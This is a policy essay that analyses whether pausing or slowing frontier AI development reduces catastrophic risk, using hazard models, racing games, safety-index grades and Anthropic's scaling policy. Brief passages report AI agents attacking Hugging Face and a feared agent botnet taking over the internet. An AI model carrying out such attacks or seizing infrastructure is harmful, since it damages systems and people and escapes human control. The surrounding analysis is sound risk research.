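A pause lowers total risk if what researchers learn during it prevents more hazard than the pause adds. On the 12-month path with a learning rate of 0.1, the hazard still to come is 0.36 at the outset. Pausing for a month before starting adds about 0.01 of state hazard, so the pause is worthwhile if researchers learn enough in that month to prevent more than about 2.8 percent of the 0.36.

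A full year's pause at the start would cut the chance of catastrophe from 30 to 16 percent if learning continued at its normal rate of 0.1, but would raise it to 38 percent if researchers learned nothing until stronger models existed. A pause at the right time would therefore greatly reduce the risk, but one that comes too early for useful research only adds state risk, which grows the longer the current situation lasts.

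In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Amodei wrote that he objected to the six-month pause proposed in 2023 because models at that time could not act coherently in the world or deceive anyone to a significant degree. He compared studying their alignment to learning human psychology from experiments on bacteria. He thinks the situation has changed completely, and calls current models "an almost endless gold mine of insight" into what can go wrong.

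His comparison is a better explanation of why a pause in 2023 might have been useless than of why it would have been harmful. If the models were that weak, the state risk of keeping them for another six months was also very low. With a state hazard of 0.0001 a month instead of 0.01, the pause would have been worthwhile if researchers had learned each month how to prevent just 0.03 percent of the later hazard. The stronger objection to pausing then was probably that it would have delayed AI's benefits. Amodei also cares about that delay, but it isn't a matter of total risk.

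His description of current models does support slowing down now. If researchers could study them almost endlessly, they wouldn't need the next generation for a while. One position in Dafoe's research agenda is that safety needs two years with the finished system. Someone who holds that position would disagree with slowing down now, because most of the useful learning couldn't start until the system was finished.

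Stronger models may also help people learn faster, because the models can do the research themselves. *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, an essay on the EA Forum, argues that human alignment researchers are too scarce and slow, so automated research will be very important. A slower frontier would delay the best automated researchers. But the essay also argues that time matters even when AI does most of the alignment work, because the safety work has to be finished before the next, more dangerous stage. A developer can already use its existing AI assistants for safety research, and better assistants would speed up capability research too.

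### Amodei's extra year or two

Amodei gave two reasons for his change of mind in September 2026. He believed AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. The attack on Hugging Face also alarmed him. He feared that within 6 to 12 months, a similar but more capable group of agents could take over the entire internet with a botnet (a network of hijacked computers) and cause perhaps hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

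He argued that an extra year or two before models reached critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk, if developers used the time to advance alignment. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* lists more careful operations, research into how models work inside, and more testing among the uses he wanted for that time. He was arguing for restraint, so his argument doesn't support the claim that risk falls when a leader merely loses interest in the next model.

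In the illustration, one extra year lowers the chance of catastrophe from 30 to 24 percent, and a second lowers it to 21. It is debatable whether that is a great reduction, but the result depends on the learning rate, which nobody has measured and for which Amodei gave no figure. Mowshowitz complains that Amodei asserts, with little argument, that good operations and moderate caution can make the risks acceptable. Amodei also promises that Anthropic would stop if it found that it could not build AI safely, but Mowshowitz sees no explanation of how it would find that out.

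Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, one of the rival leaders who endorsed the essay, linked it to his own proposal for a standards body, according to Business Standard. The body would test frontier models before release and might eventually coordinate a slowdown. A few days before the essay came out, OpenAI's Pachocki wrote that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at full speed for much longer. Sloan (2026) quotes this passage in *Pacing consensus* as a sign that the industry was coming to agree. The apparent agreement would be more persuasive if any of these leaders had said how much safer a given delay would make their models.

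Governments mostly focused on who would be ahead after a slowdown. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that President Trump rejected a slowdown because "whoever wins AI wins", while China's *Global Times* called the essay an attempt to hold back Chinese AI. Neither reply shows that the extra time would be useless for safety.

Lifland (2026), writing for the AI Futures Project in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, thinks a slowdown of a year or two is far too short and that it would take many years to make the risk very small, even with AI helping with the safety research. Because America's lead over China is nowhere near that long, he thinks an international agreement is probably necessary. He would pause AI research as soon as possible and use the time to negotiate one.

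The two men may partly be aiming at different levels of risk. In the illustration with a learning rate of 0.1, even a five-year path leaves a 17 percent chance of catastrophe, and slowing further can't bring it below about 9.5 percent, because state risk accumulates while people learn. A year or two is enough to cut the risk by a third, but getting it below 5 percent takes more time as well as faster learning or less dangerous models in the meantime.

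A single leader might not be able to pause for even a year. In *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy*, CA23 (2026) believes that Anthropic is racing to build the most capable AI it can control and then plans to use its lead for alignment research. CA23 expects that lead to be less than a month. In the illustration, pausing for a month at the start lowers the chance of catastrophe from 30.3 to 28.6 percent. That reduction is worthwhile, but racing to gain the month could easily add more risk than the pause removes.

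### Can a developer make up the lost time?

Another objection to slowing down is that it may only store up progress for later. Chips that a leader doesn't use for capability research this year will mostly still work next year, when the leader will probably have more chips. If it then uses them all for capability research, the frontier could advance suddenly, and people would have less time to react to each new level of capability.

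Suppose the leader pauses for a year before starting the 12-month path, and its computing power doubles in that year. By the square-root relation, it then moves about 1.4 times as fast and finishes the path in 8.5 months. The extra computing power saves 3.5 months, about 30 percent of the pause, so the frontier arrives 8.5 months late.

| What happens during the year's pause | Later pace unchanged | Faster pace afterwards | Faster pace, and hurrying is dangerous (ζ = 2) |
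|---|---|---|---|
| Safety learning continues at 0.1 | 16% | 17% | 21% |
| No learning | 38% | 40% | 48% |

The chance of catastrophe without a pause was 30 percent, so a jump removes only part of the benefit of a productive pause. If hurrying is dangerous, a jump makes an idle pause considerably worse. A jump also skips the models in between, which could do further harm that the table leaves out. The attack on Hugging Face gave developers a useful warning because, as Amodei notes, nobody was hurt and the damage was minimal. A developer that goes straight to a much stronger model might miss the chance to learn from a small accident.

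How much a leader could jump depends on why it slowed down and what it did with its chips. A leader that expects little profit from the next model may order fewer chips, which leaves it with no reserve, although its rivals might buy them instead. If it rents its chips to customers, it can move them back to research as soon as its contracts allow. It can also take back chips it lends to safety researchers, so restraint doesn't remove the danger of a jump and only makes it more likely that people will have learned something before it happens.

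Ideas can accumulate during a delay, as chips can. Lifland estimates that Anthropic's six-week delay to pretraining, with the rest of its research continuing, postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days, though he suspects his model slightly understates the postponement. Researchers can keep testing better methods during the six weeks and use them in the later training run, so the company may recover most of the time it seems to have given up.

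Slowing the use of AI in research looks more effective. In his November essay, Amodei suggested a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a developer could use a significantly stronger model to improve future ones. Lifland estimates that this would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by 3.5 to 5 months. Anthropic is trying a 14-day version, which would delay these milestones by about two and four weeks, respectively, if the company kept it up. These are medians of very uncertain forecasts, but they suggest that limiting the use of AI in research can delay automation much more than a visible pause in training, even though the limit is less dramatic.

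### Pollution and the monopolist

Economists have studied a similar problem with pollution. Firms that don't pay for the harm they cause tend to produce too much, and the standard remedy is a tax equal to the harm. In *External Diseconomies, Corrective Taxes, and Market Structure* (1969), James Buchanan pointed out that this tax can fail under monopoly. A monopolist already produces less than competing firms would, which may offset some or all of the excess, so the tax could reduce output too far.

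In the market from the earlier examples, with a unit cost of 60, competing firms sell 40 units and a monopolist sells 20. If each unit does 20 of harm to outsiders, the best output is 20, because the buyer of the twentieth unit values it at 80, just enough to cover the cost and the harm. The monopolist already sells this amount without aiming to, and a tax of 20 per unit would cut its output to 10.

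But Buchanan also warned that the monopolist's output would be right only by chance. If the harm were 5 per unit, the best output would be 35, and if it were 35 per unit, the best output would be 5. The monopolist would sell 20 units in each case, because its choice depends on customer demand and production costs, which the harm to outsiders doesn't affect.

A complacent AI leader's pace depends on its present profits, the gain from the next model and how secure its lead is. If researchers discovered that the next model was twice as dangerous as they had thought, none of these would necessarily change. The replacement effect might delay an advance by four to ten months, as in the example based on Ruble's rule, when safety required a delay of several years or no delay at all.

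The comparison with pollution is also too favorable to the leader, because developing AI more slowly can increase the total risk. This can happen if the leader cuts its safety research by as much as its capability push, so that the world spends longer with models that nobody has learned to make safe. A factory that produces less, by contrast, pollutes less even if the reduction is the wrong size.

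## What happens to risk if a less careful developer takes the lead?

A leading developer that slows down can make its own next models safer and still raise total risk if the delay lets a less careful rival overtake it. Whether the slowdown reduces risk overall depends on how likely a rival is to overtake it and how much more dangerous that rival would be in the lead.

### The break-even point

Suppose the chance of catastrophe is 20 percent if the leader moves fast and stays ahead, 12 percent if it moves slowly and stays ahead, and 40 percent if a less careful rival overtakes it. Suppose also that a fast leader has a 10 percent chance of being overtaken. The total risk with a fast leader is then 0.9 × 20 + 0.1 × 40, or 22 percent. With a slow leader, it is 12 percent plus 0.28 points for every percentage point of the leader's chance of being overtaken. Slowing therefore lowers the total risk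 as long as the slow leader's chance of being overtaken is below about 36 percent.

In general, the break-even point is (F + d(R − F) − S) / (R − S), where F, S and R are the risks under the fast leader, the slow leader and the rival, and d is the chance that the rival displaces a fast leader. In the table, d is always 10 percent.

| Case | Fast leader | Slow leader | Rival | Slowing helps if the chance of displacement is below |
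|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting example | 20% | 12% | 40% | 36% |
| Rival much more dangerous | 20% | 12% | 80% | 21% |
| Rival slightly more dangerous than the fast leader | 20% | 12% | 24% | 70% |
| Rival exactly as dangerous as the fast leader | 20% | 12% | 20% | 100% |
| Complacent leader that gains little safety from the delay | 20% | 19% | 40% | 14% |
| Complacent leader that cuts its safety work | 20% | 23% | 40% | It never helps |

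Slowing is nearly always worthwhile if the rival is as careful as the leader, because it then hardly matters if the rival takes the lead. But if the leader was never careful and slows only because the next model would add little profit, a small rise in the chance of being overtaken cancels the benefit of slowing.

The comparison also depends on how secure the lead was to begin with. In Reinganum's model, an incumbent is more likely than not to lose the race for a drastic advance. If a fast leader had a 50 percent chance of being displaced, total risk would already be 30 percent, and the break-even point in the starting example would rise to 64 percent.

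These calculations assume that only the leader can cause a catastrophe. Suppose instead that the rival has a separate 20 percent chance of causing one from second place, and that the risk with the rival in the lead stays at 40 percent. The total risk is then 36 percent if a fast leader keeps its lead and about 30 percent if a slow one does. The break-even point rises to 65 percent because keeping the lead now reduces risk by less.

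I think the slow leader's 12 percent risk is the weakest part of the starting example. A leader needs time to bring its risk down that far, and a longer slowdown makes displacement more likely. In the earlier illustration of safety learning, an extra year lowered the chance of catastrophe by a fifth, from 30 to 24 percent. A similar cut here would reduce the slow leader's risk only to 16 percent, which would lower the break-even point to 25 percent. A leader four months ahead would struggle to achieve even that reduction, since a rival at the normal pace could catch up well before the year was over.

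### How careful are the likely successors?

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) is the broadest comparison of developers' safety practices. The institute is a nonprofit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from technology. Seven outside experts graded nine developers on 37 indicators in six areas, using evidence up to 3 June 2026. The highest possible score is 4.3.

| Developer | Overall score | Overall grade | Grade in December 2025 | Safety frameworks | Existential safety |
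|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | C+ | C+ | B- | D+ |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | C | C+ | C+ | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | C | C | C | D |
| Meta | 1.32 | D+ | D | C- | F |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | D- | D | D- | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | D- | D- | D- | F |
| xAI | 0.65 | F | D | D | F |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | F | D | F | F |
| Mistral | 0.33 | F | Not graded | F | F |

Safety frameworks are companies' published rules for identifying and handling dangerous capabilities. Existential safety covers companies' plans and research for controlling systems that match or exceed human abilities.

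If Anthropic lost the lead, OpenAI or Google DeepMind would most likely take it. Their scores are 0.4 to 0.7 points lower than Anthropic's, while DeepSeek's is 2.2 points lower. Nobody knows how to convert these scores into probabilities of catastrophe, but OpenAI and Google DeepMind look more like the table's slightly more dangerous rival than like the rival in the starting example.

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Winter 2025* (2025) had already found a clear divide between the top three companies and the other five it covered. Between the two editions, four companies' grades fell and only Meta's rose.

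Nationality does not predict these grades well. The three developers that failed are American, Chinese and European. Z.ai and Alibaba, both Chinese, scored better than Meta on current harms, which includes tests of how safely models behave. But neither they nor DeepSeek had published a safety framework, and the Future of Life Institute attributed their ratings largely to Chinese regulation rather than to their own leadership on safety.

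Z.ai, Alibaba, DeepSeek and Mistral all release open-weight models, which adds a risk even if the company is otherwise careful. A developer that keeps its model on its own computers can add safeguards later or withdraw it. Once people have downloaded a model, its developer can't take it back, and users can retrain it to remove its safeguards. If an open-weight developer took the lead, anyone could download the most capable model in the world, including people who want to misuse it. Outside safety researchers would also have much better access to the leading model than they have now.

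### What the grades leave out

Reviewers had to rely mostly on what companies disclosed, so they couldn't easily tell poor safety from secrecy. The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that it can't verify companies' claims or assess their spending on protecting models from theft, and that it may undervalue safety culture. Only five of the nine companies answered its survey. The indicators included whether a company answered the survey and whether it had endorsed a 2025 call to prohibit superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe. A careful company that disagreed with that call, or preferred not to publish its methods, could lose marks for reasons that have little to do with accidents.

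Good marks from reviewers don't guarantee safe operations either. OpenAI scored highest on risk assessment because it ran broad tests and worked with outside testers. About a month after the reviewers stopped collecting evidence, its models attacked Hugging Face.

The more basic problem is that the grades describe companies in their present positions. DeepSeek has never had the world's most capable model, so nobody knows how it would behave with one. It might take more care once it had more to lose and governments were watching it closely, but its small safety effort might also be inadequate for a more dangerous system.

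All nine developers could also be well short of what safety requires. Mowshowitz considers even the standards that Anthropic wants others to copy "woefully inadequate". Someone who agrees might put the risk at 50 percent under a fast leader, 45 percent under a slow one and 55 percent under the rival. Slowing would then reduce the total risk if the rival's chance of taking the lead stayed below 55 percent, but by at most 5.5 points.

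### Precautions shrink with the lead

A narrowing lead can raise risk even if nobody overtakes the leader. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) traces this concern to formal models such as *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2016). In these models, the advantage of being first can make unsafe development attractive even when that makes harm more likely.

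A race between two developers, with invented numbers, shows how a lead affects risk. Suppose ten months of precautions would make a powerful new system completely safe, and each month provides a tenth of that safety. The winner gets 100 and the loser gets 50, unless the winner's system causes a disaster, in which case both get nothing.

If the leader is two months ahead and takes four months of precautions, the rival can finish first by taking slightly less than two months of precautions. The rival would then have about a 20 percent chance of getting 100, for an expected payoff of 20. If it let the leader win, it would have a 40 percent chance of getting 50, which is also an expected payoff of 20. If the leader took any longer, the rival would do better by cutting its own precautions and overtaking. So the leader can take at most four months, and the chance of disaster is at least 60 percent.

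The next table repeats the calculation for other leads, and for rivals that would get more or less out of the leader's success.

| Leader's lead | Lowest chance of disaster if the loser gets 0 | If the loser gets 50 | If the loser gets 80 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 90% | 80% | 50% |
| 2 months | 80% | 60% | 0% |
| 4 months | 60% | 20% | 0% |
| 5 months | 50% | 0% | 0% |

A leader that loses half its lead must give up precautions, unless the rival expects to do nearly as well in second place. The slow leader's 12 percent risk in the break-even calculation then rises as its rival gets closer. A leader could also gain more time by sharing the benefits of winning with its rival.

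A close race can be unsafe even when every developer would prefer a safe one. *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) models developers that start level and copy whatever strategy earns more. An unsafe developer moves s times as fast as a safe one, but has a probability p of losing everything in a setback. If the final prize is close and far larger than the earnings along the way, developers do better if all are safe than if all are unsafe when p is above 1 − 1/s. But an unsafe developer takes the whole prize from a safe one, so copying favours safe conduct only when p is above 1 − 1/(3s).

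If cutting corners makes a developer 50 percent faster, these thresholds are 33 and 78 percent. Between those two levels, developers end up unsafe even though all of them would be better off being safe. With a speed gain of only 10 percent, the range is still wide, from 9 to 70 percent. When the prize is far off, ordinary earnings matter more and safe developers usually prevail, if setbacks or detection are likely enough. So the effect should be strongest when developers believe a decisive advance is near.

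A slower leader can also bring more developers into contention. In Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' model, speed improves a firm's chance of reaching AGI first, while safety lowers the chance of disaster but delays AGI. When more firms share the same resources, they shift towards speed, which brings AGI sooner and makes it more likely to end in disaster.

In a simplified contest where each firm's chance of winning equals its share of the total speed, a firm gains proportionally more from speeding up when it has more equal rivals. A lone firm gains nothing by going faster. If one of two equal firms speeds up by 10 percent, its chance of winning rises from 50 to 52.4 percent, a relative gain of about 5 percent. If one of five equal firms does the same, its chance rises from 20 to 21.6 percent, a relative gain of about 8 percent.

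Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' result is about the number of firms, and a leader that slows down doesn't create any new ones. But a developer a year behind a fast leader may see no point in racing for first place, and might start racing if the gap fell to two months.

The same model suggests that limiting developers' computing power, a common remedy, may not always improve safety. According to UChicago News, extra resources may improve safety when there are few competitors, because each firm can spend more on safety as well as on speed. Wioletta Dziuda, one of the model's creators, suggests limiting the number of competitors and supporting those that remain. Those firms would be in a position similar to that of a secure leader, though policy would have put them there.

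### An experiment on falling behind

Fernández Domingos and Han tested whether people in a race become less careful when they fall behind. They analysed the choices of 338 participants recruited online, who played in pairs as competing technology companies. In each round, a player chose either Safe development, which moved it forward one step, or Unsafe development, which moved it forward one and a half steps and paid more immediately. A race lasted at least five rounds, and nine on average. The player ahead at the end won 100 units, far more than players earned in a round.

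A winner could lose everything in a setback. The maximum chance of this was 10, 60 or 90 percent, multiplied by the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen Unsafe. Fernández Domingos and Han had predicted that players would be more careful when the maximum was 90 percent than when it was 60, but found no significant difference. They also found that players' general attitudes to risk didn't predict their choices.

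They then looked for other patterns, and the clearest was that players tended to copy an opponent's recklessness. For a player who was level with the opponent and had just chosen Safe, an Unsafe move by the opponent multiplied the odds of choosing Unsafe next by about 1.8. A player who would otherwise have chosen Unsafe half the time would then choose it about 65 percent of the time.

The effect of position was smaller and less certain. When both players had just chosen Safe, each step of lead lowered the odds of choosing Unsafe by about 26 percent. A player who chose Unsafe half the time when level would choose it 43 percent of the time when one step ahead and 57 percent when one step behind. This result was barely significant in one of the two full statistical models (p = 0.048) and not significant in the other (p = 0.113). The pattern also seems to reverse for players who had just chosen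 Unsafe against a Safe opponent, since they were slightly more likely to choose Unsafe again when ahead.

The title *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development* overstates the evidence. Fernández Domingos and Han warn that the associations aren't necessarily causal and that they didn't plan these analyses in advance. Every player also had a rival, so the experiment can't show how people behave without one.

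The game's results are harder to apply to AI because only players who won or tied could suffer a setback, so a player who stayed behind could choose Unsafe at no risk. A real developer in second place can cause a catastrophe that ruins everyone, including itself. The Future of Life Institute, which publishes the safety index, also funded one of the two researchers.

### A pause that depends on the lead

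Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (February 2026) linked precautions to competitive leads by making the company's commitments to delay depend on its competitors. Anthropic's earlier policy had committed it not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards, whatever its competitors did.

Anthropic has committed to delay development and deployment if it has built, or is about to build, a model that could roughly double the pace of AI progress, and it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon do the same. The delay would last until Anthropic can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has "a significant lead". If there is strong evidence that every competitor at that level of capability has strong safety measures, Anthropic has committed to match or exceed them, delaying its own models if necessary.

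Neither commitment covers the most worrying case, a close race with a careless competitor. Anthropic's reason is a verbal version of the break-even argument. It wrote that if one developer paused while others continued without strong protections, the least careful would set the pace and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* reports a second justification, that the old rules discouraged Anthropic from admitting that a model had reached a dangerous level, because doing so could trigger very costly measures or a pause.

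The policy leaves the size of a "significant lead" to Anthropic's judgment. Suppose Anthropic is four months ahead and considers anything under three months insignificant. If it stopped and its nearest rival kept to the normal pace, the commitment would last one month. That greatly limits the chance that a rival takes the lead, but it also limits the benefit. The rule could encourage a developer to race for a bigger lead to have time to be careful later.

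Reviewers for the safety index found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause on their own, in some cases because of competitors. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) took this as a sign that the voluntary system was eroding before governments had set up a durable alternative. If several developers make their caution depend on everyone else's, one careless company near the frontier can release all of them from their commitments.

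*Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a forum post by someone who had pushed for the change, says it was smaller than it may look. Anthropic had always reserved the right to revise key commitments if other developers weren't making similar ones. In an April 2026 update, Anthropic also clarified that it might pause in other circumstances.

In November Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, on top of delaying its next pretraining run. The lead commitment doesn't seem to have required either step, since Amodei put the gap between American frontier companies at no more than a few months. Rivals and the public can't count on a company to be more careful than its rules require. Anthropic also plans a policy framework on the pace of AI development by 15 January 2027, according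 to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026).

### When the leader hurries back

Even a leader that isn't overtaken may panic and rush toward the end of its slowdown. Google set aside its caution about chatbots within weeks of ChatGPT's success, and pressure from Airbus contributed to Boeing's mistakes with the 737 MAX. A leader that relaxed while well ahead may also have let its safety team shrink, leaving fewer people to check the rushed work.

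Suppose the slow leader in the starting example has a 60 percent chance of never facing a serious threat, a 25 percent chance of keeping its lead by rushing, and a 15 percent chance of being displaced. If rushing raises its risk to 30 percent, the total risk is 0.60 × 12 + 0.25 × 30 + 0.15 × 40, or 20.7 percent. That is only slightly better than the fast leader's 22 percent, even though the chance of displacement is well below the break-even point of 36 percent. If the leader stayed calm under threat, the total would be 16.2 percent. If rushing raises its risk above about 35 percent, the slow leader's total risk exceeds the fast leader's.

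A displaced leader may also rush to regain its place, adding a second source of risk. If the new leader poses a 40 percent risk and the old one independently poses a 20 percent risk, the combined risk after displacement is 52 percent. The break-even point in the starting example then drops from 36 to 28 percent.

A leader could avoid some of this by deciding in advance when it would speed up again and which precautions it would keep. It would still lose time, but it would be less likely to drop its tests right after a rival released a better model.

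### Could a newcomer be safer?

A new leader can be more careful than the one it replaces. Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic partly because they wanted a greater focus on safety, and Anthropic scores higher than OpenAI in the safety index's 2026 grades. Its Claude 3 Opus ended GPT-4's year at the top of Epoch AI's capabilities index, the longest lead so far.

If a careful developer with a 12 percent risk and a careless one with a 40 percent risk are equally likely to replace the leader, the average risk after displacement is 26 percent, and the break-even point rises from 36 to 61 percent. If the chance of a careful successor is only one in four, the break-even point is 44 percent.

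A leader that slows down for safety is most likely to lose its lead to a company that didn't. That company may be ahead because it has more chips or better ideas, but it may also have skipped the precautions that delayed the old leader. Past changes of leader may make the likely successor look safer than it would be, because the old leaders in those cases hadn't slowed down for safety.

Even a careful newcomer adds a competitor, which in Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' model pushes every firm towards speed. They see more promise in a publicly supported project whose purpose is safety rather than winning. According to UChicago News, such a project could offer a safer route to AGI and lead private competitors to be more cautious, and Switzerland is pursuing a similar approach. But to replace a private leader, a public project would need enough computing power to reach the frontier, and a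 government that had paid for that computing power might not accept second place.
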